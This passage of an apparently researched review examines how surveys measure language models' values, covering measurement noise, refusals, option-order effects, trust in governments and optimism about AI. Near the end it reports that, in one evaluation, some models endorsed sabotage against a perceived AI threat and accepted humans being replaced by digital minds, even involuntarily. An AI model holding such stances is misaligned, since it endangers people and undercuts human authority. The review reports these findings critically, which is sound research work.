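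The ratio tests whether the survey can tell models apart, not whether models as a group differ from people. Suppose the models' average answers in the invented example cluster around 8.5 on a ten-point scale and the human average is 4. A ratio of 1.2 would make any ranking of the models doubtful, but noise of that size would rarely turn an 8.5 into a 4. In the actual study, all ten models with a position landed in the self-expressive half of the map under neutral prompts. The evidence for this shared lean is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one model's coordinates.

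Because the spread between models is the denominator, the ratio also depends on the choice of models. If the panel had contained only models that agree closely, every ratio would have been higher, even if each model were just as steady. A wide spread lowers the ratio, so an unsteady model can still pass. On the question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes even though 25 of the other 29 prompts changed its original answer. Its answers varied by 1.23 points, but the models differed from one another by 2.16, which gives a ratio of 0.57.

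Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1.0 before interpreting a model's position. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. The rule could also discard evidence of a lean that all the models share. Such a lean would lead them to give nearly the same answer to a question, which makes the denominator small and the ratio more likely to exceed 1.0. Different models would also lose different questions, which would make their positions harder to compare.

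The 42% is probably on the high side, because adding the two spreads is cautious. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual method is to add the squares of the spreads and take the square root. The invented example would then give √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, just under the threshold, and GPT-4o's ratio for happiness would fall from 1.19 to 0.84.

The small open models also account for 40 of the 49 failures. The three commercial models fail on 9 of their 30 pairs, and six of those failures are GPT-4o's. Nguyen and Ahmad don't know why GPT-4o is so much noisier than GPT-4o-mini, which they questioned in the same way. They suggest that a larger model may vary its wording more, and that their software then counts the different wordings as different answers.

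On the other hand, the study understates the random noise in the commercial models, especially Claude, whose settings made all ten repeats identical, so its seed spread is zero on every question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer two survey questions ten times on behalf of each of 340 real respondents. The repeated answers had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. The missing noise may well be small, although playing a described person is a different task from answering as an average human being.

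Some models are far apart vertically on The Economist's map, but the questions behind that axis are not noticeably noisier than the rest. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, the ratio exceeds 1.0 for 25 of 58 pairs on these questions, compared with 24 of 59 on the self-expression questions. The ratio differs much more between individual questions, with a median of 0.00 for the qualities that children should learn and 1.38 for abortion. Trust in other people is borderline, with a median of 0.96.

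### Refusals as missing data

Under all 30 prompts, Llama3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B gave no usable answer about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model on the map because a position requires answers to all ten questions.

Recording a refusal as zero spread would make the model that refuses most often look the most consistent, so Nguyen and Ahmad leave those pairs out and report 117 instead of 120. They also tried filling in AceGPT-7B's missing answer with the middle of the scale, which placed the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They don't endorse that position because it depends on an answer the model never gave.

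Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also backfire. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often declined the survey's question about how important God is. The reworded question had a median ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten, but the ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

Some newer models also refuse often. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in English and Chinese. Even after retries, 13% of the items had no valid answer. The share ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2, and every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese.

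The models also skipped some subjects more than others. On one questionnaire, they left 36% of the extraversion items unanswered, but across the battery they skipped less than 4% of the items about dominance or about harming some people to benefit others. Llama3.1-8B did the opposite in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, where it always rated its happiness but would not rate abortion. The instructions probably explain much of this difference. Shao and colleagues had the models answer as AI systems, for which an item about social life makes little sense. Nguyen and Ahmad told their models they were human, which removes that reason for refusing but not the tendency to avoid taking sides on contested moral questions.

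Nguyen and Ahmad point out that safety training is most likely to make a model decline the questions that best separate societies. The remaining answers are therefore a skewed sample. Of the map's questions, models are most likely to decline those on abortion and homosexuality, the two most partisan.

### Option order, labels and wording

In multiple-choice surveys, a model may respond to an option's position or label as well as its meaning. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, strongest in the smallest models. GPT-2 would seem to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population depending on which sex was listed first.

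The researchers removed this bias by averaging over the possible orders. The base models then gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more between questions but were still closer to random choice than to the census results. Even GPT-4, which matched people best, was closer to the census than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This result undermines some claims about which people a model resembles. A model that spreads its answers evenly looks most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Earlier work found base models closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that these groups' answers were the closest to an even split. This explanation does not easily extend to recent chatbots such as Claude Sonnet 4, because its answers to the World Values Survey were often at the end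 of the scale.

Other models favour the end of the list. *QSTN* (2025) summarises an experiment in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than 20 times as often after the researchers moved it from the beginning to the end. Since the bias differs between models and formats, presenting the options in several orders is safer than applying a fixed correction.

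*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares shuffling the answer options with other prompt changes in four families of open models. It measures consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question. On opinion questions, including some from the World Values Survey, consistency was 0.89 with paraphrased instructions but only 0.33 with shuffled options. Shuffling also reduced consistency to 0.49 on factual questions, so the problem is not limited to questions about values.

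The order of the options can change the apparent effect of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on texts expressing particular opinions and measured how far the models' agreement with those opinions shifted. When the order of the options was reversed, the shift usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer a number in the list rather than the opinion beside it.

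In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models playing five different characters. For a substantial share of the items, meaningless changes to the prompt, such as new symbols for the options, accounted for more of the variation than the choice of character did.

### Forced answers and free text

Most of these experiments require the model to choose an option, and this requirement can affect the result. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this using a political questionnaire with 62 statements, four degrees of agreement and no neutral answer. When they did not insist on a choice, four of their ten models gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model gave valid answers only 76% of the time. Stronger instructions, such as adding "or I will lose my job", produced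 more valid answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop answering.

Small changes in wording also shifted the results. GPT-3.5 came out much further left and more libertarian when told to state its opinion than when asked how it perceived the same statements. The gap was larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to argue for a clear position in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Because the change is so one-sided, it more likely reflects a tendency to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an essay, than a real difference in political outlook.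 Either tendency would distort a score for optimism or trust just as easily.

A neutral option can make an apparent preference disappear. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between saving people in two countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison with two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

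A model might choose a neutral option to avoid a sensitive subject, so the preference it gives when forced to choose is not necessarily an artefact. Qwen's noncommittal ratings in Dang and colleagues' study may have been evasions of this kind. Researchers can test a forced preference by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question. If the preference stays the same, the model probably does have a lean, though perhaps a weak one. Even then, the lean may have little effect on the advice a chatbot gives, because users seldom forbid it to stay neutral.

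### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan and colleagues also tested three assumptions behind claims that a model shares a culture's values. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, so their results don't depend on small models.

One study tested stability by putting 180 opinion questions to the models, reversing the order of the options, and asking for either a number or the full text of an answer. These format changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise-to-signal ratio compares noise with differences between models, so this test adds a comparison with differences between human societies.

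They found similar instability in a realistic hiring task, where models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values. The preference between individualist and collectivist letters depended on whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook changed greatly when the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating.

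Khan and colleagues tested extrapolation, which means predicting a model's other values from a few measured ones. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the results were close to chance, both for real national data and for models answering on behalf of the countries. The weakness is therefore not specific to models, but it means that a model's individualism is not a safe guide to its attitude to risk or authority.

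In the steering test, the models were told to answer as people from 15 countries. The average distance between the models' answers and the countries' answers was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. Using software to optimise the prompt with real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people from another country would be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating its citizens.

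This method worked better for Tao and colleagues for some countries, but they compared only two map coordinates, and errors on separate questions can cancel out within a coordinate. Comparing single answers with national averages may also explain part of the gap Khan and colleagues found.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Recent models generally give similar answers when a questionnaire is repeated. Shao and colleagues gave each questionnaire five times and found that answers varied much less between repeats of one model than between different models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent. But in the survey simulations with 340 respondents, the reliability of GPT-5.4-mini was only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, so a model that is consistent on one task may not be on another.

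Sensitivity to the prompt also seems to be falling, though not everywhere. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) report that choices between gambles mostly became steadier over five generations of OpenAI models, while Claude Opus 5 remained far more sensitive to the prompt than three rival models. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) reversed the answer options on 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes. Across their models, average scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.93.

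This result is compatible with the low consistency that Kamal and colleagues found. They counted changes in individual answers, whereas Einwiller and colleagues compared averages over many items, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. A score based on a single question, such as the one about trusting other people, has no other items to offset a change in the answer.

The amount of noise also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt moderately affected how models described their own values but hardly changed their decisions in concrete scenarios. Scenarios may therefore be more reliable, although the changes in Khan and colleagues' hiring task went well beyond rewording.

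Even a steady questionnaire score may predict very little about what a model writes. Einwiller and colleagues also had models do realistic writing tasks on political issues and measured how often the texts endorsed authoritarian views. Across 14 models, the correlation between how often a model's texts endorsed these views and its multiple-choice score was 0.01. This estimate is rough because the sample is so small, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.61.

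## Trust in governments, institutions and other people

A chatbot often has to assume something about how reliable other people are, such as when a user asks whether to pay a deposit before seeing a flat or whether it is worth reporting a bribe to the police. Researchers have used the word "trust" for three different things, and a model could score high on one and low on another.

General trust is trust in people the respondent doesn't know. The World Values Survey asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful. The European Social Survey asks for a rating from 0 to 10.

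The World Values Survey measures confidence in institutions by asking respondents how much confidence they have in each of a list of named organisations, such as the police or the press.

Researchers measure deference to official positions by asking a model open questions, such as "Is China an autocracy?", and judging how far its written answers side with the government. There is no standard survey question for this.

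Even among people, confidence depends on the institution. According to King's College London's *UK has internationally low confidence in political institutions, police and press*, 67% of Britons had confidence in the police in 2022, but only 24% in the government, 23% in parliament and 13% in the press. Confidence was 39% in the EU and 36% in trade unions.

### Few published answers

Nobody appears to have published a similar list for a current language model. Tao and colleagues and The Economist both used the question about trusting people, but they combined the answer with nine others to place each model on a map. Nguyen and Ahmad report how noisy the answers to this question were, and five of their twelve models exceeded the noise threshold of 1.0.

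The closest recent work is by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each question 20 times. Because they left out questions about the respondent's own country, the European Parliament and the United Nations were the only institutions whose trustworthiness the models had to rate. They show the individual answers only in a chart and base their analysis on how closely a model agrees with each human respondent:

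agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

On the 11-option scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a model that answers 8 have an agreement of 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. A model that always answers 5 has an agreement of at least 0.55 with everyone. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement (0.75), but it tends to choose the middle of the scale, so its high score may reflect noncommittal answers as much as shared attitudes.

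Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions from their main analysis because at least one model declined each one all 20 times. Most of these questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions.

Other researchers have asked models to answer on behalf of people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave two small open models the demographic details of 685 survey respondents per country, then asked 42 questions, including several on social and institutional trust. As the title indicates, the answers followed the models' assumptions about each country. They show what a model expects Greeks to think of their parliament rather than what it would tell a Greek user about it.

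*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) also had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo answer as citizens of particular countries, but left out trust in neighbours because it varies with personal experience. That objection applies to many questions about trust. A person's confidence in the police may come from having dealt with them, whereas a model's answer can come only from its training.

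### Answers that change with the language

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of model or language matters more. They gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The wording came from the survey's questionnaires for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Each model answered each question 300 times per language.

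With so many answers, they could compare whole distributions instead of averages. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all the answer options. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

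Most of the divergences were close to zero, but a small divergence can correspond to a considerable difference in answers. Suppose a model says that most people can be trusted in 90% of its English answers and 60% of its Chinese answers. The divergence is only about 0.09, but a survey researcher would consider a gap of 30 percentage points between two countries large.

Answers diverged more between English and either form of Chinese than between the two forms of Chinese. When Han and Liu arranged all twelve model-language combinations by similarity, the combinations grouped mainly by language. An American and a Chinese model answering in English thus tended to be more alike than either model was to itself when answering in Chinese.

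This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' finding that asking in Chinese made models only slightly more similar to Chinese people, because a change of language can shift a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the language's speakers. When Han and Liu placed models and about 6,800 survey respondents on a common ideological scale, the people were clearly separate from the models in all three languages.

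They also showed the models short texts with a liberal or conservative slant before some of the questions. On corruption, for example, the liberal text described reforms that had made progress, while the conservative one described continuing scandals and public cynicism. Across all topics, the conservative texts moved the models' ideological position most in English, and the liberal texts moved it most in simplified Chinese. So the same information may affect a model's answers differently depending on the user's language.

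Han and Liu give no separate results for trust or confidence, so their finding may not hold equally for those questions. The comparison also leaves out some sensitive questions that the survey did not ask in mainland China. Kazemi and colleagues counted 18 missing questions in their own selection, on subjects including elections. Some of the questions most relevant to trust in government are therefore the hardest to compare.

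### Governments in their own languages

The Economist's evidence that answers in a country's language favour its government more where the press is less free comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study used written answers instead of ratings. The researchers selected 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, because such a country's media are likely to supply much of the text about its politics. They asked two GPT models and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, in both English and the local language. A language model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country.

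In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about as critical in the local language as in English, while the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language. The link with press freedom also held when the researchers compared the local language with Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

To check the pattern for China, nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time.

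These percentages show only which answer is more favourable. Both answers in a pair could criticise the government, or both could praise it.

Waight and colleagues propose that the difference comes from training text. Governments that control the media publish large amounts of free, consistently worded text, other websites copy it, and developers collect it along with the rest of the web. The researchers looked for this process in China, using about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or distributed through an official app.

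They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the state articles. The share reached 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this text.

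Next, they gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from Chinese web pages, so they had probably seen this material in training.

The last step was an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. After further training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. In one example, the original model's answer described China as an autocracy, while the answer from a version with more of this training rejected that description and presented China as a democratic country.

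The experiment is the best evidence that such text can cause the effect, but it doesn't show how much of the effect in commercial models comes from state media. Training on other state-controlled news, and even on random Chinese web pages, also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the difference between languages could therefore reflect how people write about their own country. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The models in the main audits were old by 2026, but the researchers replicated both the Chinese and the cross-country results with the newest models available at publication.

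### How far models repeat Chinese official positions

In October 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published a broader test of recent models. It asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). An answer counts as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or argues for government authority. Scores run from −1 to +1, and mixed answers score zero.

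DeepSeek R1 had the strongest lean, followed by Qwen3.8 Max, and Grok 4.7 had the weakest. But a model's country of origin only partly predicted its lean. The Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro scored below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and South Korea's Solar Pro 4 scored above several Chinese models. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed documented areas of abuse.

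DeepSeek's latest model often declined political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. Many endorsed the official position instead, so counting refusals would have missed most of this lean.

Like Waight and colleagues, Ozerov found that most models gave more favourable answers in simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Ozerov also tested another possible reason for the gap, that a model takes the language as a clue to who is asking and what they expect. Some models gave more favourable answers when told in the system prompt that they were working for a company in mainland China than when told that the company was in the United States. Training text may still have an influence, because a model would also have to learn from text what a Chinese audience expects. But state media need not have changed the model's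 answers for every audience.

Forcing the models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer was expected. So a multiple-choice questionnaire on the same subjects would have been a poor guide to what these models write. The lean also appeared when nobody asked for an opinion. In some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

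Under this definition, a model that correctly states a fact appears to lean towards China if the fact matches an official position. The score also combines agreement with Beijing and support for government authority, which are different attitudes. Since the questions all concern China, we can't tell from a high score whether a model defers to the Chinese government in particular or to governments in general.

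### Whether trust is a value

Trust is a poor fit for the definition of a value leaning, which requires a question with no simply correct answer, because some institutions are more trustworthy than others. Reporting a bribe to the police may be sensible in one country and dangerous in another, so a model that trusted every police force equally would be consistent but badly informed.

Deciding whether to trust someone involves estimating how likely they are to be honest and weighing the possible loss. Suppose a buyer can save $50 by paying a stranger $100 in advance, but would lose the $100 if the stranger were dishonest. On average, the deal pays off if the chance of honesty exceeds 100 / (100 + 50), or about 67%. One model might put the chance at 60% and another at 75%, and evidence about similar sales could show which was closer. Two models that agree on 75% might still give different advice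 because one gives more weight to the possible loss. Only the second difference is a value leaning, and it is close to risk appetite. A survey question about whether most people can be trusted doesn't separate the two.

Wightman and colleagues provide some evidence that such surveys measure circumstances as well as values. They tried to predict how closely each person's answers matched a model's. For most models, knowing the person's country helped much less with predictions on 21 questions about basic personal values than on the full set, which also covers institutions and public policy. They suggest that answers to the full set may partly reflect a country's political climate and media.

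Researchers could isolate the leaning better by varying the evidence in the question. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) described people who differed in competence, benevolence and integrity, and found that these qualities predicted how much trust the models expressed. The researchers worried that the models might be repeating the research literature on trust, so they added four scenarios and compared the answers with those of human participants. A similar experiment could describe courts with better and worse records on bribery. If a model's confidence in the courts followed their records, it would be responding to evidence, and any remaining difference between models would be a better measure of a leaning.

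Public opinion can't serve as the correct answer for how much a model should trust an institution. British confidence in the police fell from 87% in 1981 to 67% in 2022, according to King's College London, but we can't infer from this whether the police became less reliable. Where a government controls the press, high public confidence may partly result from that control, and a model that matched local opinion would reproduce any such effect.

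Deference is sometimes appropriate. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies influence models' answers about vaccination schedules in a similar way. A parent who asks when a child's next vaccination is due usually needs their country's official schedule.

A good answer should therefore vary with the institution and the country. Changing the answer about the same government with the language of the question is harder to justify, because the government's record stays the same. Someone who writes in Chinese may be more likely to live in China and face different risks, which could justify different advice about criticising officials in public, but not a different answer to whether China is an autocracy.

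## Optimism about the future

Optimism, like trust, mixes estimates of what will happen with attitudes towards it. Researchers who call a language model optimistic may mean any of four things.

General optimism is the expectation that things will usually go well. Psychologists measure it with the Life Orientation Test, in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best."

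*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines optimism bias as the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. This is a forecasting error, so someone who expects success with good reason doesn't have the bias.

Approval of a technology is the view that it will do more good than harm.

A cheerful tone is only a way of wording a reply.

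Suppose a user plans to open a café that takes bookings through AI software, and 60% of similar cafés survive for three years. A chatbot calls the plan wonderful and the software a great help, then puts the café's chance of surviving that long at 40%. The reply is cheerful and favourable to the technology, but the forecast is too pessimistic. On the Life Orientation Test, the same model might choose the midpoint for every statement because it has no personal future to be optimistic about.

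### Scores on optimism tests

*Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) reports optimism scores for several OpenAI and Llama 2 models. All except the smallest Llama 2 model scored above the human average. GPT-4 scored relatively low on optimism despite its high score for self-confidence. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Some statements on the test are about the respondent's own luck and prospects, which a model has to invent. A high score may also reflect a flattering self-description rather than any expectation about the future.

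*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses a test with a similar weakness. The model estimates how likely an event is to happen to an abstract person, and then to itself. If it rates itself as more likely than the person to experience good events, or less likely to experience bad ones, this counts as optimism bias. The method makes sense for people, who can't all be luckier than average, but a model is right to rate its own risk of illness as lower than a person's.

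### Attitudes to human-level AI

*Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge as broadly as people do. The study appeared in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, and its preprint is *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025).

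The researchers wrote 39 questions with answers from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Respondents rated their excitement about AGI, their trust in it, and its likely effects on areas such as healthcare, jobs, privacy and inequality. Seven models answered on three consecutive days around New Year 2024, and 337 people in three groups answered in the following weeks. Two groups came from university networks in Serbia, and their most common age group was 18 to 24. The third came from an international community of futurists and was older and more highly educated, although Serbia was again the most common country.

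The table gives the average scores. The last column shows the change in each model's total score over the three days, divided by the number of questions.

| Respondent | Average score | Change per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.12 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.96 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.78 | 0.18 |
| PPLX 70B | 3.55 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.52 | 0.10 |
| Bard | 3.32 | 0.31 |
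| Futurists (71 people) | 3.09 | – |
| First university group (134) | 3.07 | – |
| Second university group (132) | 2.75 | – |

The models were moderately positive, averaging 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the people were neutral, averaging 2.97. The gap of 0.80 is a fifth of the scale's range. Bojić and colleagues also divide the scores by five to get percentages. The human average becomes 59.4%, which looks mildly favourable only because the neutral answer, 3, becomes 60%.

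Even Bard, the least favourable model, scored higher than every human group. The changes between days are too small to explain this gap, but they make the ranking of the models uncertain. Every model received the same wording and format, so the study can't rule out that the models tend to choose high numbers. The models also answered in English, while people answered a Serbian translation, which could have affected the scores.

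The human groups may also have been less favourable towards AI than people elsewhere. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked respondents to rate AI from 0 (it will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm), and the average was 56.7. Most were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits (77%) and worried about their risks (70%). PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* likewise describes a representative American sample that agreed somewhat more with positive statements about AI than with negative ones. When the scores in the table are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the people in Bojić and colleagues' study average 49 and the models 69. The British average is more than a third of the way from the first figure to the second, although the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

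Bojić and colleagues worry that models could gradually change public opinion. As people use AI more, its favourable answers might make them complacent about AGI or persuade them to adopt the same view. Companies could also direct their models to promote company interests. However, the study did not measure any effect on users. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found that using a chatbot for the first time changed people's immediate attitudes but not their hopes for AI's effect on society. This is only mildly reassuring, because Bojić and colleagues are worried about the effects of years of use.

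### Newer models and AI as a recommendation

All seven models in the AGI study are old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested a related attitude in 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It studied the models' advice and estimates, which are closer to ordinary use than ratings of their own excitement.

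Researchers first asked language models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, using prompts that didn't mention AI. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. The share ranged from 41% for investments to nearly all the lists for study and start-ups. No one can say what the correct share would be, and asking for the "top" or "best" options at present, as the researchers did, seems to increase recommendations of AI.

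The researchers therefore tested the models on wages, which they could check against US government records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs in those records with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry and year. The models overestimated the recorded wages by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In a second test, the researchers changed only the job title in the description. An AI-related title raised the wage estimate by 10.2%, while the recorded wages of the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher than those of their matches.

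These wages are an imperfect benchmark because the records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for a type of job in an area, rather than what the employer paid. If employers pay AI specialists further above that rate than they pay other workers, part of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. A third test avoids this problem by using the number of degrees and other credentials that colleges awarded. Relative to the actual numbers, the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models favoured AI in both the wage and credential estimates.

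### The futures models prefer

*What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, published by Gundlach on 15 November 2026, is a small evaluation of what models prefer for humanity's long-term future. Gundlach wrote some of the questions, had OpenAI's Astra refine their wording, and adapted others from the collection *Hard Cases for AI Behavioural Design*. The questions cover decisions such as how to run a leading AI company and how to distribute philanthropic money. The project took about two weeks, and language models wrote all the code. Gundlach designed the evaluation to cost less than $20 to run.

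The models' preferences were surprisingly similar. They were relatively comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the change was not voluntary. They generally accepted people handing decisions over to AI if the welfare gains were large enough, but rejected bargains with rogue AIs. They preferred a world with several centres of power to one dominated by a single AI.

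The models disagreed more about how large the gains had to be, about human authority, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Anthropic's models stood out on human authority. Some models would recommend a pause even during extremely high economic growth, and some endorsed extreme measures, including sabotage, to prevent a perceived threat from AI.

Gundlach calls the work exploratory and has yet to test how robust the answers are. This gap is serious because Khan and colleagues found that an apparent preference can disappear once a question offers a neutral option. The results are also little evidence of optimism in forecasts, since a model can accept digital successors on the condition that welfare rises greatly without predicting that it will.

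### Forecasts of good and bad outcomes

Measures of forecasting accuracy usually treat overestimates and underestimates alike, so they don't reveal optimism. A direct test would compare the average forecast with how often the good outcome occurred. If a model gave 100 start-ups an average 60% chance of success and 45 succeeded, its forecasts were 15 percentage points too optimistic on average.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure the direction of the error without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and health. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their score is

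skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had a positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. The highest was +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored as pessimistic. When a scenario stated the probability, every model reported it and the skew was zero.

The formula shows whether the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is not a measure of optimism. A model that assigns 80% to success and 20% to failure scores zero, even if most such ventures fail. If it instead assigns 50% to success and 65% to failure, it scores +15 and counts as optimistic, although its probability of failure is higher than its probability of success.

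The separate averages for good and bad outcomes, which Cho and Koshiyama report for some models, are more informative than the skew score. GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes an average probability of 57.3% and bad ones 55.8%, so it was nearly balanced despite its skew of +13.1. Cho and Koshiyama attribute that score to inflated estimates of both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave good outcomes 43.4% and bad ones 48.9%, which suggests a slight lean towards pessimism. Because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say whether that lean is an error.

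Another of their experiments measures something closer to optimism. They added a background sentence to a scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience or none. A favourable sentence raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable one lowered them by only 7 to 10. The models may give more weight to good news, or the favourable sentences may have contained stronger evidence.

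Models can also sound gloomier than people. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), each model answered a question about climate change 100 times. Every model, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered that it was very or extremely concerned every time, compared with 49% of human investors. However, someone can be very concerned about climate change and still expect the world to solve it. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both highly concerned answers about the climate and favourable answers about AGI, so its approval of AGI probably didn't come from general optimism.

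### Why models approve of AI

Training text could explain either approval or fear of AI. Bojić and colleagues point out that popular culture mostly presents AGI as a threat, which should make models negative about it. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion increasingly links AI with growth and innovation. Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know which kind of text has more influence.

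One comparison in the AGI study partly isolates the effect of post-training. PPLX 70B is a version of Llama 2 70B with further training, so both were first trained on the same text. Llama 2 scored 0.41 higher, but PPLX's answers changed by the same amount over three days, so the difference may be noise.

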